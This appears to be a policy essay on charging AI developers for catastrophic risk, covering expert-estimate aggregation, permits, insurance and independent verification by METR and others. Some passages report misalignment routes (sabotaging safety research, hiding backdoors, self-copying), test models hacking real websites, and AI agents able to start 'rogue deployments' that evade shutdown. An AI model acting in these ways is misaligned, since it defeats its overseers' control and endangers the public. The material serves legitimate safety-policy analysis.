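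Dividing in proportion to capability takes only one test score per model, but a model that scores 80% on a hacking benchmark isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40%. If an attack requires a model that scores at least 70%, the weaker model contributes nothing to it. The regulator would do better to convert scores into an attacker's chance of success, as Murray and colleagues do in their risk models, and divide in proportion to how much each model raises that chance.

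Developers can easily count how much a model is used when it runs on their own servers, but not when people download it and run it themselves. Use is a suitable measure for harms that grow with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and such errors probably become more frequent as more systems rely on a model. But an engineered pandemic would take only one user, so a little-used model could be the most dangerous.

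It therefore makes sense to divide the harm from accidents among models according to their use, and the harm from attacks according to their capability. Shapley's method can be kept for cases where only two or three models could have caused the harm.

Experts who give a figure for 2030 are thinking partly of models that do not exist yet and of companies in countries that would levy no charge. The difference between 0.08% and 1% by 2030 roughly measures what rapid progress adds, about 0.2 percentage points a year, but no single company causes rapid progress. A government that divided the entire figure among the models its own companies sell now would therefore overcharge those companies.

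### Five experts and one bill

Suppose five experts agree on the event, the period and the method of division, but their estimates of one model's yearly risk are 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The event would cause a loss of $100 billion.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
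| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 1 in 2,700 | $37 million |
| 75th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| Mean | 1 in 450 | $222 million |
| 95th percentile (with five experts, the highest answer) | 1 in 100 | $1 billion |

To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For small probabilities, this amounts to averaging the number of zeros. Here the ordinary mean is 22 times the median and higher than four of the five answers.

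All of these rules give a figure between the lowest and highest estimates, but the best figure sometimes lies outside that range. *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (Brothers 2005) gives an example in which the chance of rain starts at 50% and weather forecasters then each say 55%. If they rely on separate evidence, two of them justify a forecast of 60%, and ten justify about 90%. AI experts mostly rely on the same papers and benchmark scores, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters.

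### The case for the mean, and against it

A charge is supposed to equal the expected loss. If the regulator thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is

(p₁L + p₂L + p₃L + p₄L + p₅L) / 5,

which is the mean probability times L, or $222 million. A regulator that charged the median in many such cases would collect less than 5% of the harm it expected.

The mean also gives the same total risk whether a regulator assesses dangers separately or together, unlike the median. Suppose one expert sees a 3 in 10,000 risk of a cyberattack and no risk of a pandemic, a second sees the reverse, and a third sees no risk of either. The median is zero for each danger but 3 in 10,000 for both together, so a developer charged on the median would owe nothing if the regulator assessed the two dangers separately. The mean is 1 in 10,000 for each and 2 in 10,000 for both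 together.

The main objection to using the mean is that one expert can largely determine the charge. The expert who said 1 in 100 accounts for 90% of the mean. If that expert said 1 in 10 instead, the charge would rise from $222 million to about $2 billion. Experts who know how the regulator will use their answers may exaggerate. An expert who wants to stop AI development can multiply the charge by nine this way, but one who wants no charge can hardly reduce it.

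American nuclear regulators faced this choice when they asked a panel how often pipes carrying a reactor's cooling water would break. A few answers were several orders of magnitude above the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) reports that the choice of averaging method affected the result more than anything else the analysts varied, including their correction for overconfidence. They used the geometric mean, and Commission staff explained at a public meeting that this stopped a single very high or very low answer from dominating.

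Brothers thought it reasonable to use the geometric mean. The case for a simple mean assumes that all the experts know the subject equally well, which may not be true, and an overcautious figure can divert money from better uses. The geometric mean was also close to the panel's median and broadly consistent with the record of working reactors.

These are good reasons when a regulator is deciding how large a pipe break a plant must be able to survive, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was. They are weaker when the figure determines a payment for expected harm. The Commission itself declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose, because the results depended so much on the averaging method. AI has no operating record that could show whether the middle of expert opinion is about right.

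An extremely low answer can also distort the geometric mean. If the lowest of the five experts said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the charge would fall from $10 million to $2.5 million. A single answer of zero, which several people gave in the 2022 tournament, would reduce the charge to zero. The median is much harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't change even if the expert with the highest estimate were certain of catastrophe.

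Dropping the highest and lowest answers greatly reduces the total, because the highest makes up 90% of it and the lowest almost none. That is sensible if the expert who gave the highest answer is careless or dishonest, but it discards the panel's most useful answer if that expert has noticed a danger the others missed.

The mean is therefore the right basis for a charge, provided the regulator deals with doubtful answers before averaging them. It could require each expert to give a probability for every step of the risk model, so that reviewers can see which step makes an answer unusual and ask for the evidence behind it. Paying experts for accuracy might also help.

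The regulator also has to choose the panel, which can matter as much as the formula. If every panellist gave their group's figure from the Institute's study, a panel split equally between worried specialists and sceptics would have a mean of about 10%. With nine sceptics to every worried specialist, the mean would be about 2%. A government should probably fix the membership before anyone gives an estimate, and use the same panel for all developers.

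### A surcharge for uncertainty

A regulator could base the charge on a high percentile of the risk estimates instead of the mean, so that a developer pays more when its model's risk is less certain. This would give developers a reason to find out more about the risk.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of posing a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance of posing none. Its mean risk is 1 in 10,000, for which the charge is $10 million. If a test revealed whether the model was dangerous, the developer would owe $100 million with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, which still averages $10 million. A charge based on the mean therefore doesn't reward testing itself, although the developer might benefit from fixing a problem that the test found. If the charge were based on the 95th percentile, the developer would owe $100 million for the untested model. Testing would reduce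 the average charge to $10 million, so the developer would be willing to pay $20 million for the test.

But $100 million is ten times the expected harm. Developers also cannot remove all the uncertainty, because no test of a model can reveal how many terrorist groups will want to use it. A new company that cannot afford extensive testing would pay more than a large rival with an equally safe model.

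The 95th percentile also drops to zero if the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 4%, so the developer owes nothing even though the expected loss is still $4 million. Developers would therefore aim to get that chance just under 5%, and would gain nothing by reducing it further.

A modest surcharge on top of the mean avoids most of this. Let m be the mean probability, q the 95th percentile, and k a fraction that the government chooses. When q is larger than m, the developer pays

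L × [m + k(q − m)],

and otherwise it pays L × m. With k at one tenth, the untested model owes $19 million, which makes any conclusive test costing less than $9 million worthwhile. When the chance of danger is 4%, the developer still owes $4 million. The regulator could leave out of q any uncertainty that developers can do nothing about, such as the number of attackers.

### Charging too much, charging too little, and revising the charge

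If the model that the five experts disagreed about is worth $50 million a year, all of it to its developer, the developer would release it under a charge of $10 million (the median) but not under a charge of $222 million (the mean). If the true expected loss is $10 million, withholding the model wastes $40 million a year. If the expert with the highest estimate is right, the expected loss is $1 billion, and releasing the model causes a net loss to society of $950 million a year. If all five experts are equally likely to be right, releasing it causes an average net loss of $172 million a year.

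A developer would release a model worth $1 billion a year under either charge, so the choice of figure would mainly affect how much the government collects and how much the developer finds it worth spending on safety. A high charge may also lead companies to move to countries that do not charge, in which case the government would lose the revenue while still facing much of the risk.

A government could set a provisional charge and state in advance how far it may revise the charge in light of later evidence. In the five-expert example, it might charge $222 million and limit revisions to between $50 million and $750 million. Developers could then plan, and one expert's change of mind could not raise the charge to billions of dollars. The government would narrow the range as it received evidence about particular steps of the risk model.

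Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly narrow the gap between the estimates. A regulator that began by trusting all five experts equally should lower the charge only from $222 million to $207 million. Lesser failures happen often enough to be counted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used records of lesser pipe failures up to mid-2024 to update its pipe-break estimates, still taking the panel's geometric mean as a starting point.

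A good test can change the estimate more than ten years without a catastrophe would. Suppose a trial of the model produces a reassuring result that is ten times less likely if the expert with the highest estimate is right than if any of the others is. The mean estimate then falls to about 1 in 1,900, and the charge falls to $51 million. If the trial instead produces an alarming result that is ten times more likely if that expert is right, the charge rises to $722 million.

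## What errors in the estimate do to charges, permits and premiums

Until there is better evidence, many of the estimates a government relies on will be wrong, and the damage depends on how it uses them. Suppose a model actually has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, but the regulator puts the chance at half that.

Under a *charge*, the developer owes $5 million a year instead of $10 million, so it has too little incentive to reduce the risk. For example, a safeguard that removes the whole risk for $7 million a year would save the developer money under the correct charge but not under the mistaken one. Faivre and Cen describe the harm that such a tax misses as an unpriced externality.

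Under a permit system, a developer whose model's risk is underestimated by half needs only half as many permits as it should. If the regulator underestimates every model's risk by half, a cap of 1 in 1,000 leaves room for 20 models with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 each, instead of ten, and the true total risk is 1 in 500. The regulator can't see the excess from the permits, because they still add up to 1 in 1,000.

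Under *insurance*, the insurer bears the error only up to the policy limit. On a $10 billion policy, it expects to pay out an average of $500,000 a year when the correct figure is $1 million. At the markup that AI Frontiers assumes for catastrophe bonds, it would charge $2.5 million to $3.5 million and still make a profit on average. If its estimate were ten times too low, it would charge $500,000 to $700,000 and lose money on average. The policy would limit its loss to $10 billion, and the other $90 billion would fall on the developer, the victims or the state.

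Estimates that are too high also do harm. If the regulator's estimate were double the true figure, developers would spend up to $20 million a year to remove a risk that costs society $10 million, and the permit cap would allow only five models.

### Random errors and shared errors

When risk estimates for several models are added together, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose ten models each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and the regulator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50% too low or 50% too high. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by only about 16%. Real estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and few companies train the most capable models, so less of the error would cancel in practice.

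Even when the total is right, individual developers face the wrong incentives. Those who owe $5 million would spend too little on safety, and those who owe $15 million would spend too much. The economist Shortle studied polluted farm runoff, which regulators cannot meter but can estimate with hydrological models. He found that uncertainty in the estimates changes how much pollution control is best, who should do it, and how well different policies work.

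A bias shared by all the estimates does not cancel out. If every estimate is half the true figure, so is the total, however many models there are. Such a bias is likely because analysts use the same benchmarks, consult the same experts and work from similar lists of scenarios. A regulator that knew the size of the bias could correct for it by doubling the rate of the charge or issuing half as many permits. *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero, 2005) makes this point about a measure that overstates every firm's emissions by the same factor, but nobody knows the factor for estimates of AI risk.

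### How trading favours underestimated models

Permit trading can turn random errors into a bias. Suppose there are two kinds of model, A and B, each with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 and worth $50 million a year to its developer. The regulator estimates A's risk correctly but puts B's at 1 in 20,000. One permit covers a risk of one in a million, and the government issues 1,000 of them, which caps the total estimated risk at 1 in 1,000. A developer needs 100 permits for an A model and 50 for a B model.

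If ten developers of A models hold all the permits at first, each can sell its 100 permits to two developers of B models for, say, $750,000 per permit. The seller gets $75 million, which is more than its model was worth. Each buyer pays $37.5 million for the right to release a model worth $50 million. Every trade replaces one model with two that are each just as dangerous. Once all ten have sold, there are 20 B models with a true total risk of 1 in 500, twice what the government intended.

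This happens even if the regulator's estimates are right on average. If it had assessed A at one and a half times the true risk, its errors would balance, but B's developers would still buy all the permits. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that anyone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, because the choice favours options whose estimates are too good. The same can happen when a developer shops for insurance. If five insurers held the five estimates in the previous section, the insurer that put the risk at 1 in a million would offer the lowest premium, although the average estimate was 1 in 450.

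Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust estimates before choosing. A simple version moves each estimate part of the way towards the average for similar models. Moving B's estimate halfway from 0.5 in 10,000 to an average of 1 in 10,000 would allow 13 B models instead of 20. But this gives less credit to a model that really is safer than average.

A charge has the same weakness in a milder form. If it is $10 million for A and $5 million for B, both kinds remain profitable, so B does not displace A. The difference matters only for models worth between $5 million and $10 million a year, which developers would release if they were B but not if they were A. But a charge doesn't limit how many models developers release. In Montero's model, a tax set at the market price of a permit has the same effects as the permits.

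California's forest carbon market suggests how large the problem can become. Landowners there earn credits if their forest stores more carbon than the regional average and they agree to preserve it. Polluters buy the credits and may then emit more. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found that many projects were in places where the official average was too low for the local type of forest. In one region, the official average was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but mixed conifer forests in the wettest part averaged 150.5. An ordinary forest there qualified for credits without storing any extra carbon, and projects clustered in that part of the region. Badgley and colleagues estimate that excess credits, worth about $410 million, made up 29.4% of those they analysed. They also found projects that had received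 too few credits, but these shortfalls were far too small to cancel out the over-crediting.

The landowners did not have to falsify anything. Developers could likewise choose kinds of model whose risk the official method underestimates, even if none of them tries to lower its own estimate.

### Trading when usage is unknown

Montero studied a permit market in Santiago, Chile, that covered particulate pollution from about 600 boilers, ovens and other fixed sources. The authorities could inspect the equipment but did not know how many hours it ran, so they assumed every source ran at full capacity.

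Suppose two boilers each emit 1 kilogram an hour. One runs for 8,000 hours a year and the other for 1,000, but the authorities count both as emitting 8,000 kilograms a year. They want to halve the total. If they make both owners halve their emissions per hour, the boilers emit 4,500 kilograms. If they issue permits for 8,000 kilograms instead, the owner of the little-used boiler might eliminate its emissions cheaply and sell the permits to the other owner, whose boiler continues to emit 8,000 kilograms. Both policies meet the official target, but actual emissions are much higher with trading.

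Montero finds that trading can raise pollution when the busiest plants are expensive to clean, or when cleaner equipment leads a firm to produce less. Trading never costs more than a uniform standard, so permits can still be the better policy overall. He also considers requiring every firm to meet a minimum standard and letting them trade beyond it. This sometimes helps, but in many cases the standard adds nothing.

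The same could happen with AI if the assessment relied on a model's test scores and ignored how many people use it. A company with few customers could add strict safeguards and sell its permits to a company with a billion users. Accidents would probably become more common, even though the total assessed risk stayed the same. A minimum standard for safeguards seems worth having, because the regulator can check whether a safeguard is present more easily than it can estimate the remaining risk.

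### Why probabilities do not simply add

A permit system has to combine the risks of different models. If n models each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and do so independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten models at 1 in 10,000, this is 9.996 in 10,000, so simple addition is accurate enough.

The error is much larger when several models could lead to the same catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with the help of any of ten equally capable models. The combined risk is still about 1 in 10,000, because the group needs only one of them. Adding the ten estimates gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Adding estimates can also understate the risk. If an attack requires one model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and another to trick the grid's staff, neither model adds any risk on its own,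 so separate assessments would miss the attack.

Trading makes this harder to manage. If the developers of nine of the ten interchangeable models sell their permits to companies whose models could each cause a different catastrophe, the permits still add up to 1 in 1,000, but the true risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between the goods reflects their expected harm. A government might therefore set separate caps for, say, engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids, and allow trading only within each cap. It would still have to estimate how far the models under each cap overlap.

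### Revising an estimate after selling the permits

*(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing [(P)ReCaP]* (2022) cites a proposal to update carbon taxes continually as new information arrives. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly proposes continual estimates of how much of a fixed risk budget an AI system's data, hardware and models are using. A charge is fairly simple to revise, because the next bill goes up or down. An insurer can change the premium when the policy is renewed.

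Permits are more difficult because developers have already paid for them. Suppose new tests reveal the true risk of the 20 B models. Their developers now need 2,000 permits, and only 1,000 exist. The government could let each permit remain valid for the model its owner bought it for, but the true risk would then stay at twice the cap until the permits expire. Or it could require every developer to hold enough permits under the new estimate, which would force ten of the models off the market. That protects the cap only if the developers can withdraw those models, and they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

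A government could prepare for revisions to the estimates by selling permits that last only a year, or by keeping some in reserve. If it sold 800 of the 1,000 permits, it could absorb a 25% increase in the estimates without exceeding the cap. But the alarming trial in the previous section more than tripled the estimated risk, and no reasonable reserve would cover that. One-year permits make more sense, although they leave developers less certain that they can keep selling a model.

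Developers would also respond to the possibility that their estimates will be revised. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) examines companies that don't know exactly how much carbon they will emit. Under a tax, their best decisions depend only on their average emissions, but in a permit market those decisions also depend on how high emissions might be. A developer that feared a higher estimate might similarly buy spare permits, leaving fewer for everyone else.

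### Charging every developer for the total

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, an early version of an article she published in 1988, proposes a way to charge polluters without measuring what each one emits. If several farms drain into a stream, the authorities can measure the pollution in the stream and charge every farm for the total. When pollution x is above a target x̄, farm i pays

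tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ,

where tᵢ is a rate per unit and kᵢ is a fixed penalty. When pollution is below the target, the penalty disappears and the farm receives tᵢ for each unit of the difference. The authorities can use the rate, the penalty or both.

Suppose five AI developers each pay $1 million for every serious AI-assisted cyberattack above a yearly target of 100, and each attack does $1 million of damage. With 130 attacks, each developer pays $30 million. A developer that prevents ten attacks saves $10 million, the full value of the damage avoided, so it has reason to act itself rather than rely on its rivals. But the five together pay $150 million for $30 million of excess damage, and each pays the same amount however careful it is. If there were only 80 attacks, the government would owe the developers $100 million for a reduction worth $20 million. Segerson suggests limiting such payouts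 by setting a lower rate and relying more on the fixed penalty. Segerson and Wu (2006) consider using the tax only as a threat, and find that the result depends partly on whether the government can apply it retroactively.

The scheme suits harms that happen often enough to measure. For a catastrophe, the measured total is zero every year until the catastrophe happens, and by then the developers may be unable to pay. The government could instead charge every developer for the estimated risk of the whole industry, so that it need not divide that risk among them. It would still need to know how much each developer's precautions reduce the total, and Segerson lists the equivalent information about farms as one of the scheme's main difficulties.

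### Catastrophes that must never happen

In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a regulator that is unsure of firms' costs should set a price and when it should set a quantity. Let c be how quickly the cost of avoiding another unit of pollution rises as firms avoid more, b how quickly the harm from another unit rises as they emit more, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of avoiding another unit. The advantage of a price is approximately

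σ²(c − b) / 2c².

A price is better than a quantity if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. If slightly more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming, the harm rises steeply at that point, so the regulator should fix the quantity.

A charge or permit for AI risk applies to the probability of a catastrophe, and the expected loss rises in proportion to that probability. Each additional 1 in 10,000 adds $10 million to the expected loss, whether it is the first or the tenth, so b is zero and a charge is better under the formula. A worse catastrophe means a higher charge but doesn't strengthen the case for a cap. A cap is better if a government refuses to accept more than a certain risk at any price, as safety regulators sometimes do, because it is then in effect treating b as very large at that limit.

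A cap limits the true risk only if the estimates are right. Weitzman assumes that regulators can measure output accurately. A regulator that wanted to keep the true risk below 1 in 1,000 a year, and feared that all its estimates were ten times too low, would have to cap assessed risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. Even a perfectly enforced cap of 1 in 1,000 a year allows about a 5% chance of catastrophe over fifty years.

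Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a later result of Weitzman's that a tax works better than a quota in some fisheries where nobody knows the size of the fish stock. Fish cost more to catch when they are scarce, so fishers who pay a tax on their catch stop earlier, whereas a quota may let them continue. This doesn't apply to AI, because a developer's costs don't rise when its model is more dangerous than anyone realises.

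Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, considers a regulator that knows the average harm but not who causes it. To do as well as possible in the worst case, the regulator should set the same ceiling for everyone. The people most eager to consume will pay a tax and carry on, and they may also be the ones who do the most harm. This worst case is quite plausible for AI, since the companies willing to pay most may well have the most capable models. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows more about how eagerness to consume and harm are related.

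If a catastrophe must never happen, it makes more sense to prohibit the models that could cause it than to sell a limited number of permits for them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a form of approval for a different reason. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the regulator about the harm their AI will do, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Taxing the damage after it occurs therefore deters them too little, and taxing the expected damage in advance can lead them to test too much on the public. The regulator gets the best result by choosing between immediate release and a limited trial, then using the trial's results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a release can be reversed, which is false for a model that people can download, and withdrawing the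 product doesn't help if the trial has already caused the catastrophe.

Prohibition also requires estimates. A commentary from LawAI points out that any programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on a view of how large the risk is. Approving a model requires less precision than setting a charge. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a regulator can approve a model without knowing whether its risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but the charge would be ten times higher in the first case. Approval is difficult when estimates of a model's risk fall on both sides of the limit.

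## Who makes the estimate and who checks it

The developer knows the most about its own model, but it gains the most from a low estimate. A government could instead rely on an insurer, a public agency, or a verifier, meaning an outside body that checks a developer's risk estimate or safety claims.

| Estimator | Knowledge | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model and tests it constantly | Complete | Pays less if the estimate is low |
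| Verifier paid by the developer | Specialises in testing AI | Whatever the developer grants | Wants the developer to hire it again |
| Insurer | Prices risk for a living, but has to hire AI specialists | Whatever it demands before selling a policy | Loses money if the estimate is too low, up to the policy limit |
| Public agency | Depends on the experts it can recruit | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Earns nothing from a low estimate, but may face political pressure |

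### Anthropic's estimate of its own risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example of a developer assessing itself. The 186-page report covers the models the company had on July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic considers three dangers: misalignment, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

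For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code, or copying itself to computers outside the company. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and calculates the risk from each as

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

"Known" misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think its models already have. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many situations, so tests would probably reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss.

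| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and argues that the eight routes to catastrophe it considers cover enough of the possibilities.

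The formula has the same form as the risk models that Murray and colleagues built for cyberattacks. If every cell of the table contained a number, a regulator could multiply across each row and add the results to set a charge. But Anthropic uses words, which can't be multiplied and can cover a wide range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10%. Suppose pervasive misalignment would do $100 billion of damage, and there is a 60% chance that somebody would prevent it. If "very unlikely" means 9%, the expected loss is $3.6 billion. If it means 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $4 million.

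Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low" in February. In August it thought its arguments probably still supported that rating, but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes one such incident. During Anthropic's own tests, models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

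Mowshowitz points out that the total could not have been "very low", since Anthropic rates engineered misalignment alone as "low". He would lean towards "medium", but notes that none of these words has a strict definition. A developer whose rating rose from "very low" to "low" might therefore owe twice or twenty times as much.

Some difficulties would remain even if Anthropic provided numbers. Much of its case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to act against the company without leaving evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is wrong. A model that can hide its misalignment is harder to stop, so multiplying the average chance of misalignment by the average chance that nobody stops it would understate the risk, as multiplying averages did for the mix of skilled and unskilled attackers.

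A developer can also be mistaken about facts that it is best placed to know. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic now says that the risk in February from biological and chemical weapons was "low", not "very low" as it reported then. A charge based on the February rating would have been too small, and an outsider who had read only the February report could not have corrected it.

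### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

METR's reviews of the August report had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

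Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

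When setting a charge, their reasons for agreeing with the rating matter more than the agreement itself. If a model poses little risk because it lacks certain abilities, the estimate may be out of date as soon as the company trains a more capable model. If the risk were low because of strong safeguards, the estimate might last longer, and a regulator would have reason to reward the developer for those safeguards.

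METR saw much more for the November review, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic thought the speed-up had not reached that level.

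Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. In a companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this information could help other developers move faster. METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

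A regulator can partly address this problem by seeing the evidence privately. Tax authorities assess companies on accounts that the public never sees, and a charge on AI risk could work the same way. But secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the verifier is reliable. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifiers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can spot those that are too friendly to developers. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

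### The trial with four companies

METR had already tried a broader arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the whole industry.

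METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could still influence it. Each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. They could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

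Those compromises may have been necessary to persuade four rivals to take part. But they would not work for a charge, which depends on the comparison between companies that METR avoided. If one company owes $10 million and another owes $100 million, the verifier has to say that the second company's models are ten times as risky, and neither company can be allowed to withdraw after learning the result.

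In October 2026 Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

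Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The blogger Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank examiner has legal authority, while METR has only what Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify someone with such ties.

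METR has nonetheless published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted, including the one about the early-warning threshold. So far, its conclusions have not directly cost a developer money. If each tenfold increase in the estimate added tens of millions of dollars to a developer's bill, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a more lenient verifier.

### Licensed verifiers and the choice of a lenient one

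Several legislatures have considered licensing private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants, and verifiers would compete to certify developers against them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes the main attempts:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
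- California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026. A state agency may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose which credit-rating agency would rate the bonds, and agencies that wanted the business had a reason to give high ratings. A developer could likewise try several verifiers and hire the most lenient.

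This could happen even if every verifier were honest, just as a developer shopping for insurance would end up with the insurer with the lowest estimate. If the government instead picked a verifier at random, the developer would on average owe the charge based on the mean estimate. But the charge would vary enormously depending on which verifier was picked, so the government would do better to assign several verifiers and average their estimates.

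Supporters of licensing reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that this takes a public body with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, it would have less need for private verifiers. This argument for licensing is especially weak for catastrophes, because a verifier that understates the risk will probably go many years without being proved wrong. Investors eventually learned that the rating agencies had been too generous when borrowers defaulted.

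Weil proposes that insurers verify risk estimates, since they lose money when they underprice a risk. He concedes that for the most extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

A regulator can also change how verifiers are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested an alternative.

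About half the factories kept the existing system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other engineers then checked a random fifth of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than a shortage of honest or skilled people, caused the false readings.

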